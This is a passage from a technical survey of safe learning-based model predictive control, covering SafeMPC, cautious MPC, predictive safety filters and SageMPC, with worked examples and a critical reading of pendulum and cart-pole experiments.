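For the induction step, suppose the current plan is safe at time t and the controller applies its first entry. If the optimisation finds no plan at time t + 1, the controller continues with the rest of the old plan, which is safe because the whole plan was. If it finds one, the new plan is safe for the same reason as the initial plan. Either way, the current plan at time t + 1 is safe, which completes the induction.

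The old plan remains safe even if the GP has since changed, because its ellipsoids came from an earlier version whose error bounds were also correct. New data can change the estimate of where the plan leads, but they cannot make the earlier bounds wrong.

New data can, however, make the planning problem infeasible. According to Berkenkamp, recursive feasibility does not follow because the error bounds always contain the true dynamics but do not have to shrink with every update. In the one-state example, suppose the old GP predicts a final state between 0.03 and 0.29, and the updated GP predicts one between 0.06 and 0.32 for the same inputs. The true final state lies in both intervals, so it is at most 0.29 and the inputs are safe. But the new interval extends beyond 0.3 and violates the terminal constraint. The bounds can also widen without any shift in the mean, because β grows with the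 amount of data while σ stays almost the same far from the new measurements.

The proof therefore needs only one safe plan in memory, which the fallback provides. This makes the proof short, but the theorem doesn't guarantee how often the controller finds a new plan.

*A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025) later recovered the stronger property. Its controller guarantees both recursive feasibility and constraint satisfaction at all times, with a probability the user chooses. The optimisation can interpolate between several GP models, so after an update it can still use a model under which the old plan was feasible. The method builds its tube using a contraction metric, a measure of distance under which trajectories approach each other when a suitable feedback controller is applied.

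The two versions of SafeMPC differ in what they assume about the backup controller's inputs. In 2018, Koller and colleagues required these inputs to stay within the input limits U for every state in the safe set. The relaxed 2019 assumption lets the state leave the safe set and does not specify input limits. But δ-safety covers inputs too, so the theorem still requires the backup controller to respect the limits, including at any states the system passes through outside the safe set.

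Random disturbances are harder to include. Berkenkamp shows that the tube can be extended to cover them by adding an ellipsoid that, with high probability, contains the disturbance at all times. The squared radius of this ellipsoid grows with the logarithm of the running time, because a longer run makes a very large disturbance more likely. The growth is slow but has no limit, so the tube would eventually become too wide for any bounded safe set.

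### Choosing informative inputs

Nothing so far makes the system explore. As in LBMPC, safety does not depend on the cost, so one can choose J to make the measurements as informative as possible. Koller and colleagues use

J = −(σ₁(x₀, u₀) + … + σ_m(x₀, u₀)),

where σⱼ is the GP's standard deviation for the j-th component of the state. Minimising J makes the controller choose the state and input at which the GP is least certain, among those from which a return trajectory exists.

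The standard deviation is a sensible criterion because a measurement with noise variance λ² yields ½ ln(1 + σ²/λ²) units of information about g. In the earlier GP example, a measurement at the new point yields 1.81 units, while repeating the original one yields only 0.34 because the standard deviation there is already about 0.1. When there is no terminal constraint and every point can be measured at any time, always measuring where the uncertainty is largest is provably close to the best strategy. Koller and colleagues do not extend this result to exploration with the constraint.

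How the rule works depends on whether the system can be reset. If an engineer can put it into any state before each measurement, the optimisation chooses both the starting state x₀ and the input. If the system has to run continuously, x₀ is the current state and the optimisation chooses only the input. The controller then picks the most informative input for this moment, but the objective does not reward moving towards a region where later measurements would be more informative.

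*Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (Jagdt, Menn and colleagues, 2026) builds on SafeMPC but instead adds up the standard deviations along the whole plan. The controller can then take a less informative measurement now to reach more informative ones later.

How far the system can explore depends on the horizon. Suppose the inputs in the one-state example are limited to |u| ≤ 0.2 and the GP's mean is zero. The system can then be at most 0.45 from the origin if it must return to the safe set in one step, but about 0.84 if it has four steps, even after allowing for the wider tube and the part of the input range that the feedback needs.

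But a long horizon is useful only if the predictions are accurate enough. If βσ is 0.15 instead of 0.05, the first three radii are 0.150, 0.259 and 0.337. The third is larger than the safe set, so no plan with three or more steps exists. A controller with a fixed horizon of four would have to run the backup controller until its measurements had reduced the uncertainty enough, which may never happen if measurements in the safe set reveal little about g elsewhere. A controller with a horizon of one or two could start exploring immediately, but would later be confined to a smaller region. Koller and colleagues suggest changing the horizon during operation, for instance by increasing it when the current one yields little new information.

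Exploration also makes the GP slower, because exact computation time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Jagdt and colleagues replace the kernel with a finite sum of sine and cosine terms, with frequencies from a fixed grid. The size of the matrix to be inverted then depends on the number of terms instead of the number of measurements. They prove an error bound that holds at all states and inputs at once, as SafeMPC requires, with extra terms for the part of g that the chosen sines and cosines cannot represent.

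Their β also depends on the measurements collected, whereas the information capacity γ corresponds to the most informative measurements possible. In the example with one measurement, the corresponding formula for an ordinary GP gives β = 4.26 instead of 4.55. The difference can be larger after a long run with many measurements from similar states.

### A second trajectory for performance

A controller usually has a task besides learning, and the return trajectory is a poor basis for planning that task. In Koller and colleagues' example of a racing car, emergency braking takes little time, but the controller has to look much further ahead to judge how steering before a bend will affect the speed after it. Extending the return trajectory that far would make its tube too wide. The tube is also designed to contain the worst case, while a good plan for the task should reflect what is likely to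 happen.

SafeMPC therefore plans two trajectories in the same optimisation. The safety trajectory has T steps and satisfies all the constraints above. The performance trajectory has H steps, usually more than T, and determines the cost:

minimise the expected cost of the performance trajectory over both sequences of inputs

subject to

- the constraints of the planning problem for the safety inputs u₀, …, u_{T−1}
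- uᵢ = vᵢ for i = 0, …, r − 1,

where v₀, …, v_{H−1} are the performance inputs and r is at least 1. Sharing a single input is enough for safety, because the controller applies only the first input before it plans again. After this input, the rest of the safety trajectory leads back to the safe set. If the next optimisation fails, the controller follows that trajectory and ignores the performance trajectory.

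The car can thus choose its steering based on the whole bend, provided that it could still brake safely after the next input. A simpler design would plan for the task alone and then apply the safe input nearest to the planned one, but an input that is close in value can be much worse for the task. The joint optimisation instead compares safe first inputs by their expected cost.

The performance trajectory does not need reliable error bounds because, as with the oracle in LBMPC, a bad prediction can lead to a poor choice among the safe inputs but cannot make an unsafe input permissible. In 2018, Koller and colleagues used the GP's mean and variance at one predicted state as the mean and variance of the next, ignoring the uncertainty built up earlier in the plan. The 2019 version carries that uncertainty forward approximately.

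The same construction helps a system that explores without resets. The cost then rewards the sum of the standard deviations along the performance trajectory, so the controller can account for what it might learn several steps later. The cost also penalises differences between the predicted states of the two trajectories. They share only their first r inputs, so without this penalty the performance trajectory could head for informative states that the safety constraints would never let the system reach.

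For tasks with a target, Koller and colleagues encourage exploration through the shape of the cost function. For a one-dimensional state at distance d from the target, a simple version of this cost is 1 − exp(−d²/2). It is 0 at the target and approaches 1 far away. A state that is certainly 3 units away has a cost of 0.99. If the prediction has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2, the expected cost is only 0.82, because the state might turn out to be much closer. When the predicted mean is at the target, a certain prediction has a cost of 0 and one with a standard deviation of 2 has an expected cost of 0.55. The controller therefore favours uncertain states while it is far from the target and avoids them once it is close, without a separate term for exploration.

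## SafeMPC tested on a pendulum and a cart-pole

Koller and colleagues tested SafeMPC in simulation, on a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright and on a cart that balances a pole while moving along a rail. They used the pendulum to measure how much the controller learns, and the cart-pole to measure how often it fails and how well it performs a task.

### How the horizon affects exploration

The pendulum is 0.5 metres long and weighs 0.15 kilograms. Its state is its angle and angular velocity, and the motor is too weak to bring it back once it has tilted too far. (The paper gives the input limit as 1, without a unit. The limit is probably not 1 newton-metre, because gravity exerts a torque of at most 0.15 × 9.81 × 0.5 = 0.74 newton-metres on this pendulum, so a motor that strong could lift it from any angle.) The known model h is a linear approximation around the upright position that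 leaves out friction and assumes too low a mass, and the GP has to learn the difference.

The GP started with 25 measurements taken inside the safe set under the backup controller. SafeMPC then chose each new measurement where the GP was least certain, considering only points with a return trajectory to the safe set. The region X contained every state, so even a fall would not have violated a state constraint. The terminal constraint kept the pendulum upright, because a fallen pendulum cannot get back to the safe set within a few steps.

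To measure exploration, Koller and colleagues used the mutual information between the measurements and g, which is

½ ln det(I + K/λ²),

where K is again the matrix of kernel values between the measured points. As in the earlier GP example, repeating a measurement adds little, so the measure rewards measurements that are spread out. It depends on where they lie and not on the values observed, so a high score means good coverage but does not prove that the GP's predictions are accurate.

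One experiment compared return horizons from T = 1 to T = 5 on a pendulum that could be reset to any state before each measurement. With T = 1, the measurements clustered around the upright position and the information gained levelled off early, because the controller could never go more than one step outside the safe set. With T = 4, it covered a much larger region and did best overall. With T = 5, it was too cautious because, while the GP was still very uncertain, the fifth ellipsoid was so wide that few plans could fit it into the safe set.

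Short horizons gathered more information at the beginning, and longer ones gathered more once the model had improved. The same trade-off appeared in the one-state example, where a larger βσ ruled out long plans. The best T therefore depends on the initial data and the number of measurements, and four steps is not a general recommendation.

Because of the resets, the controller never had to carry out its return trajectories. In a second experiment, it ran for 200 steps without a reset, starting in the safe set. T = 4 was again the best horizon, and T = 5 was slightly worse. After 50 steps, T = 3 and T = 4 had gathered similar amounts of information, but after 200 steps T = 4 had gathered much more. Adding a performance trajectory of five steps increased the information for every horizon except T = 1. Presumably, locating the informative states is of little use to a controller that must be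 able to return in one step.

Koller and colleagues report no count of falls for the pendulum, so their figures on safety come from the cart-pole.

### The cart-pole task

The cart starts at position −2 and has to reach 2.6 with the pole upright. The rail ends at 3.0, which leaves only 0.4 for overshooting, and the pole must stay within 90 degrees of vertical. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

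The cart is harder to stop while it is balancing the pole. To brake without dropping the pole, the cart must first speed up briefly to get ahead of it, so that the pole leans backwards. If the controller starts braking too late, the cart will either hit the end of the rail or drop the pole.

The GP started with no data. Each run consisted of eight episodes of 50 steps, and the researchers updated the GP after each episode. They did six runs per setting, for a total of 48 episodes, or rollouts.

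With a performance horizon of H = 15, SafeMPC improved fairly steadily over the episodes for return horizons of T = 1 and T = 2, but its results fluctuated for T = 3 and T = 4. Koller and colleagues suspect that a longer return trajectory permits more aggressive manoeuvres, after which the controller has to fall back on its return plan more often. A longer return horizon was very useful for exploring with the pendulum but brought no clear benefit with the cart-pole. Without the performance trajectory, the controller found no reasonable strategy.

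### Cautious MPC as the baseline

For comparison, Koller and colleagues removed the safety trajectory and kept only the performance trajectory, with constraints that follow *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger, 2017). Like SafeMPC, cautious MPC plans with a GP and keeps a larger margin where the GP's predictions are less certain. The two methods differ in how they calculate that margin and in what happens at the end of the plan.

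Cautious MPC treats the predicted state at every step as a Gaussian variable, with a mean and a variance. For a system with one state and x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + g, without random noise or feedback, the variance v grows according to

v⁺ = (1 + s)² v + σ²,

where s is the slope of the GP's mean at the predicted state and σ² the GP's variance there. The constraint x ≤ b then becomes

mean + q √v ≤ b.

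The number q depends on the required probability. For a 97.7% chance of satisfying the constraint at that step, q is 2. If the predicted position of the cart has a standard deviation of 0.1, its mean can therefore be at most 2.8.

This condition is similar to the one SafeMPC uses for its ellipsoids, but the margins can differ greatly in size. In the one-state example without feedback, βσ was 0.05, so with β = 2, σ is 0.025. If the GP's mean is flat, the variance after four steps is 4σ², and two standard deviations are 0.10, compared with a radius of 0.268 for SafeMPC's interval.

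The Gaussian margin is narrow because the formula adds variances, as if the GP made an independent error at each step and the errors partly cancelled out. But g is a fixed function, so if the GP underestimates it at one state, it probably underestimates it at neighbouring states too. An error of 0.05 in the same direction at all four steps moves the state by 0.20, which is twice the Gaussian margin but still inside SafeMPC's interval. Hewing and colleagues accept this kind of approximation "at the cost of strict guarantees" because they consider strict over-approximations very conservative and computationally demanding.

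Cautious MPC also has no terminal safe set or return trajectory. Its chance constraints apply to each step of the plan separately, and nothing restricts the state after the last step.

These simplifications made the method fast enough for real hardware. Hewing and colleagues raced miniature cars, computing a new plan every 20 milliseconds. They first drove 20 laps with a controller that had no GP and hit the track boundaries several times. After they trained a GP on data from these laps, the average lap time fell from 10.32 to 9.61 seconds and the driving became more consistent. To reach this speed, they enlarged the margin over only the first 20 of 30 planned steps and used an ellipse that contains 39% of a two-dimensional Gaussian. The test is good evidence of performance, but the training data came from laps with collisions, which safe exploration is supposed to avoid.

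### Failures and costs

Koller and colleagues compared the two methods for three performance horizons, with T = 2 for SafeMPC. A rollout failed if the system crashed. The cost is the sum of squared distances between the cart and its goal over the last episode, averaged over successful rollouts only.

| Performance horizon H | Cautious MPC: failed rollouts | SafeMPC: failed rollouts | Cautious MPC: final cost | SafeMPC: final cost |
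|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% (42 of 48) | 0% | 281.88 | over 1000 |
| 10 | 10.4% (5 of 48) | 0% | 164.26 | 661.04 |
| 15 | 18.7% (9 of 48) | 0% | 153.16 | 163.42 |

They name two apparent causes of the baseline's failures. With H = 5, the controller plans too few steps ahead to account for how an input affects safety later. Like the car that plans only one second ahead, it can detect a danger too late to stop. With H = 15, it plans far enough ahead, but the solver sometimes finds no plan that satisfies the constraints, and the baseline has no earlier return plan to fall back on.

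The first explanation fits the large drop in failures from H = 5 to H = 10. The failure rates support the second less, since only four more rollouts failed at H = 15 than at H = 10, which could easily be chance.

The comparison also does not show how much each part of SafeMPC contributes, because the baseline lacks the ellipsoids, the terminal constraint and the fallback. A version with Gaussian margins, a terminal constraint and a fallback might have avoided most of the failures too, and testing it would have shown how much the wider ellipsoids add. The baseline's failure rate also depends on the probability level of its chance constraints, which Koller and colleagues do not state.

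SafeMPC had no failures, although 48 rollouts are too few to rule out a failure rate of several per cent. It performed poorly when the performance horizon H was short. With H = 10, its final cost was four times that of cautious MPC, and with H = 5, its cost was over 1000 and it hardly solved the task. The paper's cost formula multiplies the squared distance by 0.1, but with that factor no run that stays on the rail could cost more than about 810, so the table probably leaves it out. Without the factor, a cart that never moves from its starting point would cost 51 × 4.6² = 1079, about the same as SafeMPC with H = 5.

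The safety constraints alone cannot explain this, because they were the same for H = 15, where SafeMPC's cost was only 7% higher than the baseline's. The problem seems to come from combining a short performance trajectory with a restricted choice of inputs. A longer performance trajectory solves it but requires more computation.

The averages leave out failed rollouts, which makes cautious MPC look better than it was. They also come from few runs. Each setting had only six final episodes, and cautious MPC with H = 5 completed only six rollouts in the whole experiment.

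### What the researchers took from the true system

In both 2019 experiments, SafeMPC had to learn g, but Koller and colleagues designed its backup controller from a linearisation of the true system, which an engineer with a partly unknown system does not have. The controller was a linear quadratic regulator, a linear feedback controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared inputs.

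The 2018 paper by Koller and colleagues reports the same pattern of results for the pendulum but describes the backup controller as derived from the approximate model h, which is closer to a real application. However, the safe set was still a cautious approximation of the region from which this controller truly brings the pendulum upright, and finding that region again requires the true dynamics. The experiments therefore test the planning of return trajectories when a sound safe set is given, but not whether an engineer could find such a set from an imperfect model.

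The implementation also departed from the theory in two ways that affect the safety guarantee. The researchers set β to 2 instead of its theoretical value, so the proof of δ-safety does not cover these runs. They also computed the largest distance from an ellipsoid's centre with an iterative method, which they stopped after a fixed number of rounds. Stopping too early makes both this distance and the next ellipsoid too small, but Koller and colleagues say the result seemed accurate enough in practice.

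They also limited the GP to 150 measurements to save computing time, and selected the most informative ones when they had more. They expect that a carefully optimised version could run in real time, but they tested neither system on hardware.

### Later work and a larger system

Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues (2024), in *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC*, object that most approximations of the reachable set are either too wide or lack a guarantee. Their controller tries to avoid both faults by planning with samples of the possible dynamics drawn from the GP. If each sample is a single function for the whole plan, an error in one direction persists from step to step, as it would in the real system. In two numerical examples, they report better approximations of the reachable set than existing methods and computing times suitable for real-time use.

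In a larger test, *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) replaced the GP with an ensemble of neural networks, which copes better with large amounts of data. Where the networks' predictions disagree, the model lacks data, so the paper's method, UPSi, requires plans to stay where the predictions agree well enough. UPSi acts as a safety filter for a reinforcement learning program, changing each input the program proposes only as far as necessary to keep a safe plan available.

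UPSi was tested in simulation on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a drone with twelve state components and four inputs, using eight random seeds. It was compared with an earlier filter that also used an ensemble but did not restrict plans to regions where the ensemble's models agreed. UPSi led to substantially fewer constraint violations during learning, especially on the cart-pole and the drone, and the learned controllers performed about as well as those trained without a filter.

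For these tests, Frauenknecht and colleagues dropped the parts of the method that its guarantee depends on. They replaced the ellipsoidal tube with a Gaussian approximation similar to that of cautious MPC, planned without feedback, and softened the constraints when the optimisation found no solution. They checked the full tube separately on the cart-pole, where it contained all 100,000 simulated trajectories, but they assumed the noise bound and the Lipschitz constants were known. They name the optimisation's slow convergence as another limitation and leave hardware tests to future work.

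## Predictive safety filters: checking the actions of any learner

SafeMPC uses one optimisation to plan both the task and the return trajectory, so it chooses every input itself. A predictive safety filter leaves the task to a learner, which proposes each input. The filter applies the proposed input if a return trajectory exists after it, and otherwise applies the nearest input that allows one. Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger of ETH Zurich developed the basic design in 2018, and UPSi is a recent example.

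The two jobs are separated because a short plan is enough to check for a return trajectory, while performing well takes a much longer plan, as in the racing-car example, or a different kind of controller. The learner can be any reinforcement learning program, or even a person learning to drive.

### The filter for linear systems

*Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) considers systems of the form x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t), where w always lies in a bounded set W. As in LBMPC, w can include the error of a linear model, and a feedback matrix K keeps the real state close to the planned one. Let R be a set that always contains the difference between these two states. In the one-state example for LBMPC, where the tube radius approached 0.2, R is the interval from −0.2 to 0.2.

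If the learner proposes u_L, the filter solves this problem:

minimise ‖u_L − u‖ over u, the planned states x̄₀, …, x̄_T and the planned inputs v₀, …, v_{T−1}

subject to

- x̄ᵢ₊₁ = A x̄ᵢ + B vᵢ for i = 0, …, T − 1
- x̄ᵢ ∈ X ⊖ R and vᵢ ∈ U ⊖ KR for i = 0, …, T − 1
- x̄_T ∈ X_safe ⊖ R
- x(t) − x̄₀ ∈ R
- u = v₀ + K(x(t) − x̄₀).

The constraints describe a return trajectory with a tube around it. The cost is the distance between the proposed and the applied input, with no term for the task. If the minimum cost is zero, the proposed input is safe and the filter applies it unchanged.

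In the one-state example, x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + d(t) with |d| ≤ 0.1, both limits are 1 and K = −0.5. Suppose the state is 0.7, the safe set is R itself and T = 2. If the learner proposes 0.1, the filter applies 0.1. If the learner proposes 0.5, the state could reach 1.3, so the filter applies 0.2, the largest input that keeps the state within its limit for every allowed d.

Model predictive shielding is simpler and makes only a yes-or-no check. It simulates a fixed backup controller from the state that would follow the proposed input, and if the simulation does not reach the safe set, the backup controller takes over. In the example, a shield with the backup controller u = −0.5x would replace the proposed input of 0.5 with −0.35 and push the system back towards the centre, whereas the predictive safety filter still allows it to move 0.2 in the direction the learner wanted.

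If the filter's problem has no solution, the filter follows its last plan and then switches to the backup controller, as SafeMPC does. A proof similar to SafeMPC's shows that if the system starts in the safe set or in a state for which the problem has a solution, it satisfies all constraints forever, whatever the learner proposes. As with LBMPC, the guarantee is deterministic but assumes that W is correct. If the backup controller also keeps the planned state inside the terminal set, the problem is recursively feasible and the fallback is unnecessary.

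Unlike SafeMPC, this filter can enlarge its safe set. The problem is convex, so if it has a solution at several states, it also has one at every state between them. The filter can therefore add the region spanned by these states to the safe set, and later plans only have to reach the enlarged set.

Wabersich and Zeilinger simulated a mass on a spring with a damper. The model's parameters were off by 20%, and in place of a learner they used a fixed sum of two sine waves, chosen to produce informative measurements. With a horizon of 20 steps, the filter changed the input only near the boundary of the safe set. Without the filter, the system violated a constraint within the first few steps, although with the published matrices the velocity exceeds its limit of 1 by just over 1%. In a second run, with a horizon of 10 steps, the enlarged terminal set covered a significant part of the state space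 after 115 steps.

They estimated R from 600 measurements of the true system instead of deriving W first, and they report that R is valid for all possible disturbances with probability 0.97. But for 600 measurements, the proposition they cite gives only 97% confidence that at most about 1.4% of disturbances break the condition, while the safety theorem requires that none do.

### Nonlinear systems and learned models

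Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, extended the filter to nonlinear models learned from data. The true system is deterministic, as in SafeMPC, but its parameters are unknown. The filter plans with the best estimate f̄ of the dynamics:

minimise ‖u_L − v₀‖ over v₀, …, v_{T−1}

subject to

- x̄₀ = x(t) and x̄ᵢ₊₁ = f̄(x̄ᵢ, vᵢ)
- x̄ᵢ ∈ Xᵢ and vᵢ ∈ Uᵢ
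- E(x̄ᵢ, vᵢ) ⊂ Eᵢ
- x̄_T ∈ S_T.

E(x, u) is the set of model errors consistent with the data at state x and input u. The third constraint keeps the plan in regions where the model is accurate enough, and these regions grow as the learner collects data. A GP can provide these error sets under the RKHS assumption used in SafeMPC.

Xᵢ, Uᵢ, Eᵢ and S_T are tightened versions of the state limits, the input limits, the admissible error set and the safe set. If each limit is scaled to 1, the tightened limit at step i is 1 − εᵢ, where

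εᵢ = ε(1 + √ρ + … + √ρⁱ⁻¹).

The designer chooses ε. The number ρ is below 1 and describes how quickly some feedback controller could shrink a deviation from the plan. This controller must exist, but the designer doesn't have to find it, because the filter replans at every step instead. Wabersich and Zeilinger prefer this approach to tubes based on Lipschitz constants, which can become prohibitively large.

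The filter guarantees δ-safety if the error sets hold at all times simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, the first problem has a solution, and the admissible model error is small enough. The theorem guarantees that a small enough error exists for every ε, and its proof gives a formula, but the formula contains constants of the unknown feedback controller. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore suggest setting the admissible error by simulating the filter with many sampled models and starting states, and reducing the error until no simulation violates a constraint.

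When the problem has no solution, this version first tries again with a shorter horizon. One step after the last full plan, it looks for a plan with T − 1 steps, then T − 2 at the next step, and so on until the system is in the safe set and the backup controller takes over. Unlike SafeMPC's fallback, which follows the old inputs, this one can still choose the input closest to the learner's proposal.

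They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum with the same length, mass and friction as Koller and colleagues' pendulum. The pendulum started hanging down, and the learner had to swing it up to 180 degrees without going past 185. The motor was too weak to lift it directly. The learner used a very simple strategy of applying full torque in one direction, then in the other, and learned only when to switch. Each episode had 70 steps of 0.05 seconds, and the filter planned 20 steps ahead. After eight episodes, about 30 seconds of operation, the pendulum reached the top without having violated a constraint. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learner violated the constraints.

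The preprint shows a single learning run, so it gives no failure rate. The error sets also extended only one standard deviation from the prediction, which is far too narrow to contain every error throughout a run with high probability. The theorem therefore does not support a high level of safety for the tested filter, as was also the case in the SafeMPC experiments, where β was 2.

With the paper's values of ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, the tightening lowers the upper limit for the nineteenth planned state from 185 to about 118 degrees. A plan of 58 steps would be impossible because the tightened limits would leave no permitted states.

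### Disturbances without a limit

Neither version covers unbounded disturbances, such as a gust of wind that could have any strength. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) allows such disturbances by weakening the guarantee to a chance constraint at each step.

The model is again linear, but it now includes random noise that may be unbounded, as well as a model error that stays in a bounded set with a given probability. The filter plans with a tube that contains the deviation with the required probability at each step.

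Suppose the disturbance in the one-state example is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05 and there is no model error. Then no bounded R exists, but with K = −0.5 the standard deviation of the distance from the plan never exceeds 0.05/√(1 − 0.25) = 0.058. A tube of ±0.113 therefore contains the state 95% of the time, and the plan may go up to 0.887. If the plan stays at 0.887, the state will exceed 1 in about 12 of every 500 steps, which is allowed under the guarantee.

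Such a filter would normally fail after an unusually strong gust, because no plan from the new state would satisfy the constraints. Wabersich and colleagues avoid this by starting each new plan from the state that the last plan predicted, not from the measured state. The filter can then always continue the old plan, so the problem is recursively feasible however strong the gust was. The feedback K uses the measured state to pull the system back towards the plan.

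### When the model is wrong or too cautious

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that a filter can fail when the system deviates slightly from the filter's model assumptions. If an unmodelled push moves the system to a state with no return trajectory, the filter cannot find a safe input. They add a second planning problem with soft constraints, which the plan may violate for a penalty. This problem always has a solution, and following it brings the system back towards the states where the original filter works. It does not undo any violation that has already happened.

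A filter can also block too much. In *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control*, Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) name uncertain models and short horizons as the main causes. For linear systems with bounded disturbances, they use set-membership estimation, which discards every parameter value that the measurements rule out. For example, if x(t+1) = a·x(t) + d with |d| ≤ 0.1 and the state goes from 1 to 0.85, then a must lie between 0.75 and 0.95.

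New data can only shrink this range, so, unlike in SafeMPC, an update never makes the problem infeasible. Didier and colleagues also enlarge the safe set with earlier backup plans, which makes up for short horizons. Their simulated examples have up to 16 state components, compared with two for the pendulum.

### Filtering or planning jointly

Koller and colleagues object that a filter is detached from its learner. The learner may keep proposing actions that would violate the constraints while the filter keeps overriding them, which can lead to poor or oscillating behaviour. They give a small example in which the state is an integer, the possible moves are −1, 0 and +1, and only the non-negative states are safe. State −1 has a cost of −2, state +1 has a cost of −1, and all others have a cost of 0 (lower is better).

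The system starts at 0. A learner that ignores the constraint proposes −1, to reach the state with the lowest cost. The nearest safe move is 0, so the filter keeps the system where it is. The learner proposes −1 again at each step, so the system never leaves 0. Moving to +1 would have been safe and better than staying, but +1 is farther from the proposal. SafeMPC's joint planning would choose +1.

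The example is correct, but the learner in it never learns from what the filter does. If it trains with the filter in place, the filter is effectively part of the system it has to control. A learner that tries all three moves will then find that proposing −1 or 0 leaves the system at 0, with a cost of 0, while proposing +1 leads to a cost of −1 at every step from then on.

Joint planning as Koller and colleagues do it also requires a cost function that can be written down and differentiated twice, whereas many reinforcement learning programs can work with a reward that they only measure. Joint planning is probably the better choice when such a formula exists and the computer can plan far enough ahead. A filter can also be used when the reward can only be measured or when a human is driving, where joint planning is impossible.

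### Does training with the filter work?

A filter can make learning harder. Suppose the moves in the integer example could take any value between −1 and 1. The filter would turn every negative proposal into 0, so −0.9 and −0.1 would have the same result and the same cost. A learner that improves its proposals in small steps by following the slope of the cost would have no slope to follow among the negative proposals.

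Wabersich and colleagues describe the common remedy of adding a penalty equal to the squared difference between the proposed and applied inputs. When the applied input is 0, a proposal of −0.9 gives a penalty of 0.81 and a proposal of −0.1 a penalty of 0.01, so the learner moves towards the safe inputs. A proposal of 0 has no penalty, but the learner still has to try positive inputs to discover that they are better.

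They also point out that their filter solves a convex problem, so the applied input changes continuously with the proposal, and one can compute how much. They argue that learning can then converge about as well as without the filter, and illustrate this with a simulated car that learns to follow a trajectory. They concede that the learner may end up performing worse than an unfiltered one, which is unavoidable if the best behaviour is unsafe. Nonlinear filters generally solve non-convex problems, so this argument does not apply to them.

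For nonlinear systems, the UPSi experiments by Frauenknecht and colleagues are better evidence. Controllers did about as well with a filter as without one, which suggests that a filter need not harm learning much, though the comparison did not include joint planning.

### Safe detours

Some recent filters also require the system to settle at a target. They define a number J for each plan, which adds up how far the planned states and inputs are from the target, and require it to fall at every step:

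J(t) ≤ J(t−1) − (1 − ρ) s(t−1).

Here s is the contribution of the step the system has just completed, and ρ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 (not the same quantity as the ρ above). If J was 10, s was 4 and ρ is 0.5, the next plan's J must be at most 8.

Saccani, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aware Performance Boosting for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, object that this rules out safe detours. To get around an obstacle, a system may have to move away from its target for a while, which raises J. This objection does not apply to the original filters, which have no such condition and allow any detour from which a return trajectory exists.

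Saccani and colleagues solve this by letting ρ depend on the learner's input. While this input is large, ρ may exceed 1. In the example, ρ = 2 would allow a J of up to 14. The learner's structure makes its input fade over time, so ρ eventually returns to its fixed value and the system settles. They prove that the constraints hold throughout and that the system can follow trajectories that a fixed ρ would exclude. The proofs assume an exact model without noise, so they do not cover a system whose dynamics are still unknown.

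In their simulation, a pendulum had to reach the upright position while avoiding a moving obstacle. They trained the learner by treating the filter and the pendulum together as one unknown system, so they didn't have to differentiate through the filter. With the variable ρ, the pendulum made a detour and then settled upright. With a fixed ρ of 0.5, its path went through the obstacle.

However, the learner in the fixed-ρ runs always proposed an input of zero, so the comparison does not show what a trained learner could have achieved with that filter. The filter guaranteed the limits on angle and torque, but the obstacle was part of the learner's cost function and not a filter constraint, so the pendulum avoided it only because the learner had learned to.

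## Guaranteeing that exploration learns enough: SageMPC and its successor

The guarantees of SafeMPC and the safety filters concern only safety, and they would still hold if the system never learned anything new.

*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) closes this gap with an algorithm called SageMPC. The algorithm keeps the system safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Within a finite number of measurements, it also explores everything it can safely reach, up to an accuracy ε that the user chooses.

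Unlike SafeMPC, which learns the dynamics under known constraints, SageMPC is given an exact model of the dynamics and has to learn the safety constraint, q(x) ≥ 0 for an unknown function q. For a robot on rough ground, q(x) could be the steepest slope it can climb minus the slope at its position. The robot can measure q only at its current position, and the measurements are noisy. SageMPC fits a GP to them, under the same RKHS assumption about q that SafeMPC makes about g.

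### Pessimistic and optimistic sets

After n measurements, the GP gives a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x) for q at every state. These are μ − βσ and μ + βσ, except that SageMPC keeps an older bound wherever it was tighter. The bounds define two sets:

- The pessimistic set contains the states with l(x) ≥ 0. They are safe for every function within the bounds.
- The optimistic set contains the states with u(x) ≥ 0. They are safe for at least one function within the bounds.

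A state where q must lie between 0.2 and 0.8 belongs to both sets. If the bounds are −0.2 and 0.4, the state may or may not be safe, so it belongs only to the optimistic set. If they are −0.8 and −0.2, it belongs to neither.

As long as the bounds are correct, the pessimistic set contains only truly safe states, and the optimistic set contains all of them. New measurements can only enlarge the pessimistic set and shrink the optimistic one. The robot moves only within the pessimistic set, while the optimistic set shows where further exploration might be worthwhile.

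### Which states to measure

The robot starts in a safe set, which can be as small as one position where it stands still. A state qualifies for measurement if it meets two conditions. The robot must be able to travel from the safe set to the state and back within a time T without leaving the pessimistic set, and the gap u(x) − l(x) must be at least ε. The basic algorithm is then short:

1. Find a qualifying state and a trajectory that leads through it and back to the safe set.
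2. Drive to the state, measure q and update the GP.
3. Follow the rest of the trajectory back to the safe set and start again.
4. Stop when no state qualifies.

SageMPC can measure any qualifying state, whereas earlier methods with comparable guarantees always had to measure the most uncertain one, which may be at the far end of the explored region. Those methods also worked on a finite grid of states with very simple movements, such as one step to the left or right. SageMPC handles continuous states and nonlinear dynamics, and its bound on the number of measurements does not depend on a grid size.

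### How many measurements it takes

The algorithm must eventually stop because each measurement has to be informative and the total information is limited. The proof has three steps.

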